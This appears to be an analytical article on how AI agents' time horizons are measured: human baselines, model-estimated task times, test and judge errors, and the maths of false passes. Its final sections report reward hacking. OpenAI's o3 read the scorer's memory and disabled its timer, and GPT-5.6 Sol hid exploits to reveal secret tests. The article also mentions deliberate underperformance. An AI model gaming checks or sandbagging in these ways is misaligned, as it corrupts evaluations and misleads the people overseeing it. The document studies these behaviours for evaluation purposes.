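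Random errors of this kind matter less for a time horizon than for a single task, because labels that are too long partly offset labels that are too short. A bias that all the baseliners share does not cancel out, so the recruitment is a more serious problem than the number of attempts. But the likely direction of this bias does not support Witkin's claim that the chart exaggerates. Experienced graduates of leading universities who know people at an AI research organisation are probably faster than the average programmer. Their times would make the labels too short for an average programmer, and an agent would get less credit than it deserves.

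Witkin also objects to how METR paid its baseliners. They earned $50 to $100 an hour, so they made more money by taking longer, which would make the labels too long and make the agents seem more capable than they are. METR offered two bonuses to counter this. A baseliner who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time all baseliners spent on the task, and the fastest one received the full rate multiplied by the same average.

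The bonuses remove much, but not all, of the incentive to work slowly. At a rate of $80 an hour, on a task that takes people two hours on average, success earns a bonus of $80 and the fastest time earns another $160. If the fastest person finishes in one hour, they make $320 in total, the same as a person who succeeds after three hours. Anyone who might be the fastest, or who has other paid work waiting, has a reason to hurry. But a person with no chance of the second bonus still earns $80 for every extra hour. This could lengthen some labels, though nobody has shown that it did.

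METR describes its baseliners as skilled professionals without much context, not as typical engineers, and it defines the time horizon in terms of what such people can do. Kwa and colleagues also argue that the trend would matter even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, since in under a decade agents would still be able to do a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. This is a reasonable answer to a complaint about the level of the estimates, provided that the bias is about the same for short and long tasks. But Witkin is right that METR's sample cannot support reading "two hours" as two hours for the average programmer.

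### Tasks that nobody has timed

According to Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at each of the 228 tasks in the revised suite. For 29% of the tasks (about 66), METR could not get valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used times supplied by an expert instead.

The share of tasks with estimated times has grown as the tasks have become longer. In the original study, researchers estimated the times of 21 of the 169 tasks, or 12%. In the revised suite, the estimates are concentrated among the 31 longest tasks. If METR and Fithian define an estimate the same way, METR estimated the times of 84% of those tasks and about 20% of the rest.

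Some substitutes come from quality checks, in which a person works through a task to make sure it functions. These are real working times, but the tester may know more about the task than a newcomer would, or may be looking for faults instead of trying to finish quickly. An expert can instead estimate how long the task would take a newcomer with the right background, but this estimate is made without anyone doing the task.

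The tasks that are hardest to time matter most for measuring the best models. Most of the informative tasks for an agent with a time horizon of a few minutes have measured times, but when the time horizon is 12 hours, tasks around that length mostly have estimated times. As a result, the time horizons METR reports in hours for the newest models depend partly on expert judgement.

### Why timing fails for tasks of days or weeks

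The most obvious obstacle is cost. Suppose evaluators want to time three successful attempts at a task that takes a month, or 167 working hours. If half of all attempts fail, as they did on the longer tasks in the original study, and failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the evaluators need six people and about 1,000 hours of work. At HCAST's basic rates, that one time label would cost between $50,000 and $100,000 before bonuses. Labelling three such tasks would take more hours than all the baselines in the original study combined.

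Costs have already affected the design of shorter tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Witkin, that very few of their tasks punish a single mistake, partly to keep down the expected cost of baselines. When a task does punish mistakes, one late error can ruin the whole attempt, and the evaluators must pay someone else to start again. Long projects normally carry this risk, so a suite with few such tasks is cheaper to time but less like the work it is supposed to represent.

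People are also less likely to take on or finish long tasks. A contractor can fit a two-hour task into an evening, but a month-long one means turning down other work, and few skilled professionals can do that at short notice. Some who start will get bored, fall ill or take a better offer. Those who finish may be unusually quick or persistent, and evaluators cannot tell how long the others would have needed.

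A time limit controls the cost but distorts the label. Imagine five people who would take 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80 hours to complete a task. With no limit, the geometric mean is 41 hours. If the evaluators stop everyone after 40 hours, only the first three succeed, and the label falls to 29 hours. Raising the limit reduces this error but costs more and gives people more time to drop out. RE-Bench avoids the problem by scoring whatever people have achieved when time runs out, which works only if the scoring program can give sensible credit for unfinished work.

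Timing long tasks is also slow. Recruiting people and waiting for them to complete a month's work could easily take three months. Time horizons are doubling about every four months, so the best models would have improved a good deal before the labels were ready.

Estimates are therefore hard to avoid for the longest tasks, including those that METR added in November 2026. So METR's figure of about a working week for recent models does not mean that METR watched several people complete each week-long task and averaged their times. Kinniment and colleagues cover difficulty estimation and baselining together in an appendix to their update.

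### Quick estimates by developers

Asking people how long a task would take is much less work than timing them. The best-known example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from large open-source projects such as the charting library matplotlib and the web framework django. The developers who vetted the problems for OpenAI estimated whether each one would take under 15 minutes, 15 minutes to an hour, one to four hours, or more than four hours. A developer can make this estimate after reading a problem, without solving it.

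These bands are so wide that a one-minute correction and a 14-minute repair fall into the same one, as do a five-hour problem and a 50-hour one. Anyone who calculates a time horizon from the bands has to choose a single time for each, and the highest band has no upper limit on which to base that choice.

According to Kwa and colleagues, the developers also estimated the time for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors start without that preparation, so their times include whatever they need to learn.

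This difference may have a large effect on the measured growth rate. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, time horizons doubled about every 70 days. On their own tasks, the doubling time was 143 days for models from 2024. They suggest that the annotations may underestimate contractors' times more for the easier problems.

This could happen if, for example, a newcomer needs 45 minutes to find their way around the code before starting any repair. A problem that the developers put at 10 minutes would take the newcomer 55, and one that they put at four hours would take 4 hours 45 minutes. The second problem is 24 times as long as the first by the developers' estimates, but only about five times as long for the newcomer. If an agent's time horizon rose from the length of the first problem to that of the second, it would double 4.6 times on the developers' scale and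 2.4 times on the newcomer's. The doubling time would therefore be about half as long on the developers' scale, which is close to the gap that Kwa and colleagues found.

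## Can task times be estimated without timing people?

Evaluators can ask an expert or a language model how long a task would take, look up how long similar work took in the past, or infer the time from which AI models can do the task. These methods usually cost much less than timing people, but their accuracy is hard to check because evaluators mostly use them for tasks that nobody has timed.

Human experts make large errors too. For *FrontierFinance* (2026), a benchmark of financial modelling tasks, a finance professional estimated how long each task would take, and analysts then did the tasks. The estimates averaged 12.5 hours, about 31% below the analysts' average of more than 18 hours. The estimates ranged only from 8 to 16 hours, while the actual times ranged from 6.5 to 35. Part of the gap arose because the professional pictured someone working efficiently in a familiar routine, whereas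 the analysts had to follow somebody else's marking scheme and prepare extras such as slides.

For much longer tasks, even this kind of check usually costs too much. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need months to complete the most complex tasks in MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild entire programs. At METR's basic rates for its software tasks, timing one person for three months would cost $25,000 to $50,000.

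### A model reads the task

An evaluator can describe a task and an imagined worker to a model and ask how long the worker would need. *WeirdML Time Horizons* relies entirely on such estimates, because its author could not afford to pay people. Four models each received descriptions of 17 machine-learning tasks, a profile of the worker and examples of code that had reached various scores. For every task, each model estimated how long the worker would need to reach five different scores, which gave 340 estimates in total.

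The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The author had estimated the times for three of the tasks before looking at the models' answers, and those estimates were lower by a factor of 3 at the lowest score and 8 at the highest. The author suspects that the models' estimates don't account for what an ingenious person could do with weeks to spare, such as labelling the data by hand. With the models' estimates, Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 38 hours. Adjusting them to match the author's makes the time horizons three to eight times shorter, but lengthens the doubling time only from 4.8 to 5.7 months.

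The author's figures are guesses too, so they cannot show which set of times is wrong. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) includes a better test. To calculate how much time its models save people, Anthropic had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how many hours a competent professional with all the relevant context would need to do the same work. The average was 1.4 hours.

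Anthropic then tested Claude on 1,000 software tasks from open-source projects, for which developers had recorded both estimated and actual times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only each task's title and description. The correlation between the logarithms of its estimates and of the actual times was 0.46, compared with 0.67 for the developers' estimates. Claude's estimates therefore account for 21% of the variation in actual times (the square of the correlation), and the developers' estimates account for 45%. Giving Claude ten examples with their actual times raised its correlation only to 0.48.

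Claude ranked tasks by length almost as well as the developers did, even though the developers knew the code. The rank correlation was 0.44 for Claude and 0.50 for the developers. But time labels require the lengths themselves, and Claude's estimates of those were much less accurate than the developers'. Anthropic's description of Claude's estimates as only slightly worse is therefore fair only for ranking.

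Claude also gave times that were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones, and it overestimated more often than it underestimated. This compression would make growth in time horizons look slower than it is. Suppose a model labels a 10-minute task as 20 minutes and a 40-hour task as 20 hours. An agent whose time horizon rose from 10 minutes to 40 hours would have doubled it 7.9 times, but the labels would show only 5.9 doublings, so the measured doubling time would be about a third too long. The developers' time bands in SWE-bench Verified, which leave out the time needed to get to know the code, probably have the opposite effect.

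### A model reads a transcript of finished work

A model given a record of how the work went has more information than one given only a task description. In February, METR (2026) tried this approach with 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR wanted a cheaper way to measure how much AI speeds people up, since experiments in which people work without AI have become expensive.

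GPT-4o first shortened each transcript by summarising what the agent had done, keeping the changes to the code in full. GPT-5 then read the shortened version, worked out which requests had succeeded, and estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would need to produce the successful part. Its instructions were to count no time for rejected or abandoned work, for setting up agents, or for fixing trivial bugs that the agent had introduced.

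METR compared the model's estimates with 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated times for eight transcripts after seeing only the code changes and the issues they addressed. The correlation between the model's and the human estimates was 0.83 on a logarithmic scale, and the model's estimates were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones.

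METR's 0.83 and the 0.67 that developers achieved in Anthropic's test measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that the model estimates better. METR compared the model's estimates with people's estimates, which may themselves be wrong, rather than with recorded working times. The model also saw the finished code, whereas the developers had to estimate in advance.

In most of the 34 cases, the model's time was longer than the person's. METR suggests several reasons. The model tends to count a session as successful when someone quits without complaining. It processes each transcript separately, so it can count work that a later session undid. Staff also specialise in the tasks they do, which makes them faster than a generic experienced engineer.

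Because of such errors, METR treats its result, that staff finished these tasks about 1.5 to 13 times faster with AI, as a soft upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI took similar precautions when it had models estimate how long code written for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken to write without AI. It used the median of several noisy estimates, sorted the results into broad groups and treated the implied time saving as an upper limit.

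Transcripts from everyday work also provide few usable time labels for tasks that agents fail. A time horizon depends on the lengths of both failed and completed tasks, but METR's prompt assigns failed requests a time of zero. That makes sense for measuring time saved, but it means that a failed eight-hour repair would not be recorded as an eight-hour failure. METR also notes that people mostly give AI tasks they expect it to complete, so transcripts contain few of the hard tasks needed to estimate a time horizon.

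### The NanoGPT study

In July, METR (2026) combined interviews with a model's estimates to measure how much human research work goes into each further 1% speed-up in the NanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, entrants train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on fixed hardware. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

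Its researchers interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The two recalled spending 142 hours on improvements totalling 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. They spent most of that time on ideas that failed.

METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate how many hours of research, programming and experiments went into each record, using the code changes, discussions and logs. In the prompt, METR warned the model that it could see the solution while the engineer could not, and that a five-line change might have taken weeks. Even so, the model's estimates came to only 10 hours per 1%.

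METR's headline figure is 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour that is $2,400, which it rounds to $2,500. On the six records from the interviews, the model's total was 37% below the contributors', so METR multiplied all of the model's estimates by 1.58, which raised the model's figure from 10 hours per 1% to 16. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reported that the interviews and the model both gave roughly 16 hours, but because of this adjustment the two results are not independent.

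The correction is uncertain because it is based on only six records. Its 95% confidence interval is 1.07 to 2.62, or about 11 to 26 hours per 1%. The model also did poorly on individual records. One contributor reported spending 40 hours, mostly reading and experimenting, on a fairly small patch that the model estimated at about 7 hours.

### Why agreement is weak evidence

Even if METR had not adjusted the model's estimates, agreement with the interviews would not have shown that either was right, because both could leave out the same work. One contributor told METR that he spent roughly 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, which he did not assign to any one record. (METR's main text describes such background work as several days, so the amount is unclear.) Spread over his 18 records, 500 hours would add about 28 hours to each. The six records in the interviews took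 24 hours each on average, so including this time could more than double the estimated time per improvement. The code and discussions contain little trace of this work, and METR's correction could not add it, because the contributors also left it out of their estimates for single records.

Consistency among a model's own estimates is even weaker evidence. Anthropic varied the wording of its prompt on 1,800 conversations, and the resulting estimates correlated at 0.89 to 0.93. METR had Opus 4.6 estimate NanoGPT records as a whole and then commit by commit, and the two sets of estimates correlated at 0.88. These checks show that the model's answers are stable. But in Anthropic's test against recorded times, the correlation was only 0.46, so a model can give consistent answers that are often wrong.

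Agreement can also be a coincidence. The adjusted time horizons in *WeirdML Time Horizons* are very close to METR's, but the adjustment comes from one person's guesses about three tasks, and the author suspects the match is luck. Averaging more estimates would not remove an error they all share. To detect such an error, evaluators need measured working times that were not used to make the estimates, at least for a sample of tasks.

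### From hours to an expenditure horizon

METR estimated the human effort in order to calculate what it calls an expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent would achieve more than the researcher on a smaller budget and less on a larger one. Unlike a time horizon, the measure accounts for how much an agent improves something, not just whether it passes, and includes the cost of the computing power used in experiments.

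METR gave agents built on six models up to $10,000 each and started them from the March 2026 record. Agents typically find a few improvements early and then slow down. METR assumes that humans keep progressing at a steady $2,500 per 1%, so they eventually catch up with the agents. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest expenditure horizon, $3,300, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress. The Decoder notes that METR did not test newer models such as Fable 5 and Opus 5.

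The results depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, as METR showed by trying other values:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Increasing the assumed cost of human progress tenfold multiplies the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 by 120. METR argues that the speed-up at the point where human and agent are equal should change less than the dollar figure. That holds when the cost rises from $2,500 to $10,000, which moves the speed-up for Opus 4.8 only from 1.3% to 1.4%. But at $1,000 the speed-up is 0.12%, so the agents' advantage nearly disappears if human progress costs less than METR thinks.

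### Models misjudge how long their own work takes

Models also seem to be bad at predicting how long they themselves will take. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models to predict how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a short program or summarising a text, and then timed them. His main result is that models overestimate by a factor of 4 to 7 before starting. The median overestimate was a factor of 6.1 for GPT-5 and 3.6 for GPT-4o. The two smaller open models underestimated instead, and their predictions had no significant correlation with the real times.

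Garikaparthi also gave the models 11 pairs of tasks in which the harder-looking task took less time. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only two pairs, which suggests that it was judging by apparent difficulty. The models' estimates were not much better after they had finished a task. GPT-4o said it had spent 42 seconds on work that took 8. On six longer tasks with tools, predictions were off by a factor of 5 to 10.

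A model that mispredicts its own working time could still be roughly right about how long people take. Its training text contains many accounts of how long people take to do things, but it cannot observe its own speed, which depends on the hardware and on how many other users it is serving. GPT-5 and GPT-4o often predicted minutes for work that took them seconds, and minutes would be a more sensible answer for a person. Only comparisons with human working times, such as Anthropic's, can show how well models estimate human time.

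### Work records and prices

Many organisations already record how long real work takes, and using their records costs almost nothing. But the times depend on who did the work. For example, the open-source developers in Anthropic's test knew their code well, so their times are probably closer to those of METR's maintainers than to those of its contractors.

Task times can also come from competition records. Cybench, a benchmark of security puzzles, lists the time until the first human solution to each puzzle, which ranges from under 5 minutes to over 24 hours. If the fastest team solves a puzzle in 40 minutes and a typical team takes three hours, the listed time is 40 minutes. A time horizon based on such times would be shorter than one based on METR's averages. For the longest puzzles, the listed time may also include sleep and work on other puzzles.

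When no one has recorded how long a job took, evaluators can estimate the time by dividing the job's price by an hourly rate. A $1,000 job at $100 an hour would count as ten hours. But prices also reflect urgency, scarce skills and the client's guess about how hard the job will be, so a one-line fix for an obscure fault can cost more than a day of routine programming. The lack of correlation between price and success on SWE-Lancer could therefore mean either that prices are a poor measure of how long those jobs take or that time is a poor predictor of whether a model can do them.

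### Inferring human time from AI results

Another approach doesn't require asking anyone about time. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) uses item-response theory to estimate how difficult each task is for AI models, and then converts the difficulty into human time.

They start with a table showing which models passed which tasks, and fit this formula to it:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability that a model passes a task, θ is the model's ability and b is the task's difficulty. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. The number a measures how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. A program estimates all of these numbers together. A task that only the strongest models pass gets a high b, and a model that passes such tasks gets a high θ.

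To convert the resulting difficulties into times, Liu and colleagues fit a straight line between difficulty, b, and the logarithm of human time, using the tasks that have METR time labels. Each extra point of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time. A task three points harder than a typical 10-minute task therefore has a predicted human time of 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes. They then use the same line to estimate times for tasks that nobody has timed.

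On METR's tasks, the line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. On Cybench, the predictions account for 45%, though 92% of them fall between half and twice the first-solve time. On SWE-bench Verified, the predictions matched the developers' time bands better than direct estimates by Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did. Those direct estimates covered too narrow a range, as Claude's did in Anthropic's test. On Cybench, the direct estimates were consistently too long.

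The Cybench result covers only puzzles that at least one model solved. If every model fails a task, the results don't show whether it is just beyond the best model's ability or far beyond it. The method is therefore least useful for the hardest tasks, which evaluators most need to label.

Running models on long tasks can also be expensive. One run on one of MirrorCode's largest tasks cost $2,600, according to Epoch AI. Running 20 models on it at that price would cost $52,000, about as much as timing a person for three months. Liu and colleagues' method can work with missing results, since only 51% of their model-task pairs had results, and removing half of those hardly changed the estimated difficulties. But it still requires running enough models of different abilities on every task.

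### The circularity of AI-based times

A time horizon is meaningful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian, who reanalysed METR's data, include this condition in a checklist for judging such measures. Evaluators can test it by comparing human times with AI results, but the test is worthless if the human times are estimated from AI results, because every task that is hard for AI then automatically gets a long time.

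Estimating task times from AI results can hide agents' weaknesses. METR found that agents' time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that require operating a computer by sight than on its software tasks. A 30-minute task of this kind would therefore be about as hard for an agent as a software task that takes a person 20 to 50 hours. Evaluators who inferred its time from AI results, using a line fitted to software tasks, would label it with that longer time. A chart of success against these labels would show a neat decline but would not reveal the agents' weakness at such tasks.

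The circularity affects only some of the findings by Liu and colleagues. Their 81% figure compares AI difficulty with METR's labels, most of which come from timing people, so it is evidence that the two are related. They also report that time horizons double about every six months, and present this as independent support for METR's trend. But they used METR's time labels to convert difficulty into hours, and METR's exponential trend to justify the straight line. Their results from other benchmarks add evidence that models are improving steadily, but don't independently confirm how many hours of human work each improvement corresponds to.

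Even among METR's tasks, how hard a task is for AI is sometimes a poor predictor of how long it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. The AI results for a task in that range therefore fit a label of 2 minutes about as well as one of 30.

The relation between task length and AI success can be weak when people report the times themselves. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026), workers reported how long tasks from the labour market take and rated AI responses to them. A tenfold increase in task length reduced the odds of a good enough response by only about 24%, which would lower a 50% chance of success to 43%. On a METR-style curve with b = 1, the same increase would lower it to 9%. Errors in the workers' times may account for some of the difference, since random errors make any such relation look weaker. The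 result barely changed when the study used only times that workers gave before evaluating the responses, or only times they gave afterwards.

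## How is it decided whether an agent succeeded, and what if it cheated?

A scoring program, a language model or a person can label a run as a success or failure, and they often disagree about the same work. A systematic error in their labels directly changes the time horizon.

### Automatic tests

For a coding task, a scoring program typically runs the agent's code on a set of inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. One issue from stdlib, an open-source JavaScript library, requires a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting emoji. The developer who originally solved the issue wrote 26 test cases for ten kinds of input, such as an empty text or a negative position. Writing such tests takes skilled work, but once they exist, scoring another run takes almost no effort.

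Tests check only what their writer thought of. On another stdlib issue, an agent's function returned the list it had processed, while the developer's returned nothing, and the two functions treated gaps in the list differently. The instructions did not specify which behaviour was right, and no test covered either difference. Such tests also don't measure whether other programmers can read the code or whether the agent documented it. A test can also be too strict and reject a good solution because it differs from the one the test's writer expected.

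These gaps also affect the time labels. METR's baseliners only have to satisfy the same scoring program, so a time label measures how long a person needs to pass the tests, which may be less than they would need to produce work an employer would accept.

### Tests against human reviewers

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared automatic tests with holistic grading, in which a reviewer judges whether a project could use the work as it stands. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two open-source projects, which had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent could not see the tests, and its solutions passed them 38% of the time (95% confidence interval ±19 percentage points).

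METR's reviewers then examined one solution to each of 15 issues. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but none was ready to use. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke the project's formatting or typing rules, and one did not do its main job correctly. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole issue.

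Four passing solutions are too few to give a reliable rate. The reviewers were also METR's own staff, and both projects have unusually high standards. METR (2026) addressed some of these weaknesses in a larger study in March. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed changes to the code) by agents running five models. Nearly all of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests, and METR did not tell the maintainers whether a patch came from a person or an AI. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI patches that passed, even after METR adjusted for their inconsistency.

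METR adjusts the maintainers' acceptance rates because human verdicts contain errors too. It mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treats 68% as a full score, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets 50%. On this scale, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the tests.

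The choice of verdict has a large effect on time horizons. METR calculated them both ways, using the rough time bands that developers had assigned to the problems:

| Model | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
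| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 loses the most, which fits METR's finding that its code quality was substantially worse than the Anthropic models'. The exact figures are uncertain because SWE-bench Verified covers a narrow range of task lengths, and a two-minute time horizon is at or below the bottom of that range. The figures in the maintainers' column may also be too low, since maintainers rejected about a third of the good human patches and METR's description of the curves mentions no correction for this. METR is confident that the two measures differ in level, but it could not tell whether they grow at different rates.

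The study also doesn't show that agents are unable to satisfy a maintainer, because each agent had one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and revises. METR thinks better prompting would fix many of the complaints about quality.

The tests rarely rejected a valid patch. Maintainers looked at 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this mistake on only one issue. METR did not choose these patches at random, so the true rate could be somewhat different.

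### LLM judges of long runs

A language model can judge a run by reading its whole record, without a separate scoring program for each task. This makes LLM judges useful for work such as designing a logo, where many different results are acceptable. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) measured how often these judges are right about long computer-use runs, which consist of clicks, typing and screenshots in ordinary desktop programs.

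To test a judge, the researchers needed runs with known verdicts. Professional annotators wrote pairs of closely related instructions and recorded themselves carrying out each one, which produced 850 recordings and 166 hours of video. A recording paired with its own instruction should be a success. When the two instructions are swapped, each recording becomes a failure that still looks like finished, competent work. In one swapped example, the instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person in the recording draws a pentagon, then recolours and exports it exactly as the instruction requires.

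Reviewers then checked the labels. They kept all 850 failures but discarded 327 (38%) of the 850 supposed successes because they could not resolve their doubts about them. Professionals had recorded those runs specifically as examples of success, so human verdicts on long runs may be unreliable. The finished benchmark has 1,373 items with a median of 121 steps.

Lù and colleagues made a harder set from the 528 items that three open models had misjudged at least a quarter of the time. They tested some judges as agents, which could use tools to open individual screenshots, and others directly, with all the screenshots in a single request. The table gives the error rates of four judges on the harder set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes a judge accepts and the share of failures it rejects, so a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

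| Judge | Successes rejected | Failures accepted | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 28% | 10% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 34% | 10% | 78% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, direct | 6% | 39% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 23% | 25% | 76% |

Tools raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy from 69% to 81%, but lowered Qwen's from 78% to 70%. On the easier items, these four judges scored between 86% and 96%.

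The judges had particular trouble with harmful side effects, where the person completes the task but also does something that was not requested. One recording ends with an unrequested project update in a company-wide channel. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the recording and GPT-5.5 rejected it. GPT-5.5 recognised only 24% of such cases as side effects, and every other judge working with tools recognised fewer. A judge given only the instruction and the final screenshot did no better than chance.

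Earlier judges did worse on real agents' work. Lù and colleagues report that on AgentRewardBench, a 2025 collection of 1,302 runs by web agents, fewer than 70% of the runs each judge accepted were true successes. The figure for GPT-5.5 on AgentHorizon's harder set is about 84%. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because this measure depends on what share of the runs in a collection succeeded. The failures in AgentHorizon are also all near misses by people, whereas agents get stuck in loops, crash or drift from the task, and some of those failures are easier to spot.

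Judges are much cheaper than people. The three commercial judges in the table cost between $0.40 and $0.66 per verdict. Human reviewers needed 15 minutes on average to check whether a recording satisfied the swapped instruction. At $50 an hour, that is $12.50, or roughly 20 to 30 times the cost of a judge's verdict. All the review stages together took more than three hours per recording of about 12 minutes.

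### How wrong verdicts change the time horizon

Suppose that 10% of failed runs receive a pass, because of a weak test, a lenient judge or undetected cheating, and that every real success receives one too. If q is the true chance of success on tasks of a given length, the recorded success rate is

q + 0.1 × (1 − q)

This equals 50% when q is 0.4/0.9, or 44%. The measured time horizon is therefore the length at which the agent really succeeds only 44% of the time. On a success curve with b = 1, that length is (1 − q)/q, or 1.25, times the true time horizon. An agent with a true time horizon of 120 minutes would appear to have one of 150 minutes.

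The same reasoning covers both kinds of error. Let f be the share of failures that receive a pass and g the share of successes that receive a fail. The recorded rate is then (1 − g)q + f(1 − q). Setting it to one half and solving for q gives

measured time horizon / true time horizon = ((1 − 2g) / (1 − 2f))^(1/b)

With b = 1 and no false fails, a false-pass rate of 20% inflates the time horizon by 67%, and a rate of 25% doubles it. As f approaches 50%, the measured time horizon grows without limit, because about half of runs would pass however long the task was. The effect is larger when the curve is flatter. At b = 0.8, a 10% false-pass rate inflates the time horizon by 32%. The 80% time horizon is less sensitive, rising by 14% at b = 1 with the same false-pass rate.

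False fails push the other way, so two judges with similar accuracy can produce very different time horizons. For an agent with a true time horizon of two hours and b = 1, the error rates on AgentHorizon's harder set would give:

- 47 minutes with Gemini 3.1 Pro
- 65 minutes with GPT-5.5
- 2 hours 6 minutes with Claude Opus 4.7
- 7 hours 37 minutes with Qwen 3.6 27B

Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest balanced accuracy of the four, but it comes closest to the truth because its two kinds of error nearly cancel out. Real evaluations would probably show smaller differences, since Lù and colleagues chose items that were hard to judge. The calculation also assumes that a judge makes errors at the same rate on tasks of every length.

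False passes distort results most on the longest tasks, where real successes are rare. If an agent succeeds in 5 of 100 runs and 10% of its failures are wrongly scored as successes, it will be credited with about 15 successes, two thirds of them false.

### How METR looks for cheating

METR counts a run as cheating if the agent improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test environment or by using a method that the task forbids. In one 2025 task, OpenAI's o3 had to write fast code for a graphics chip. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 wrote code that searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned it. The code also disabled the function that the program needed to time the work properly, so the program received the right output and measured an extraordinary speed.

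METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, but cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies roughly 30% of runs. On RE-Bench the agent could read the whole scoring program, which probably made the scoring easier to exploit. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect in METR's test on one task. METR knew of only one human baseliner who had cheated in a comparable way, although a few had started their clocks late.

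At that time, METR had two ways of finding suspicious runs. On RE-Bench, its staff inspected runs with unusually high scores. This doesn't work on HCAST, where the maximum score is 1 and a cheating run looks like any other success, so METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the records of HCAST runs and report anything suspicious. Both methods raised many false alarms, and people made the final decision.

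METR compared the two methods on one set of runs by an earlier model. The model used to detect cheating found four of the five known cases, and the inspection of high scores found three, including two that the detection model also found. Five cases are too few to estimate how many both methods missed, but METR warned that its counts could be significant underestimates.

METR now has several people review each flagged run, and it normally counts a cheating run as a failure. Some reviews are easy because the agent openly describes its plan, but in others someone who knows the task has to read the code carefully.

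Even careful reviewers sometimes have to make an arbitrary choice about whether an agent cheated. In one task, agents wrote code to read the answers to a programming contest from the files they were given, but those files contained no answers. METR counted this as cheating, though it acknowledged that trying to read answers that don't exist may not qualify. In another task, the instructions allowed only a few mathematical operations, and agents often used forbidden ones. METR could not tell whether they had broken the rule on purpose or forgotten it, and left the task out of its count.

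A model's private reasoning can help show whether it cheated. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote instructions for a model to look for cheating in the reasoning behind 2,752 of o3's responses. OpenAI sent back the 15 most suspicious cases and 10 random ones, and METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about cheating. The pilot didn't measure how many cases the method missed.

Models could also lower the result by deliberately failing tasks they can do, and the outcome label would be the same as if they lacked the ability.

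### Leaked solutions

An agent with internet access can sometimes look up the answer. In the study of 18 open-source issues, some agents found the original developer's solution on GitHub, and METR excluded those runs. Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, reports that looking up answers is the most common loophole its agents use. Its organisers decided to run an LLM judge over every passing run on their leaderboard and to let the people who submit results challenge its findings. A judge can find a web search in the record of a run, but a solution that the model saw during training may leave no trace there.

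### The case of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating made one 2026 evaluation almost impossible to interpret. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than for any public model it had run in the same scaffold. METR had repaired or removed tasks that were easy to cheat on when it revised its suite in January, but Sol found other ways to cheat. On one task, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

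METR calculated the time horizon under three different rules:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

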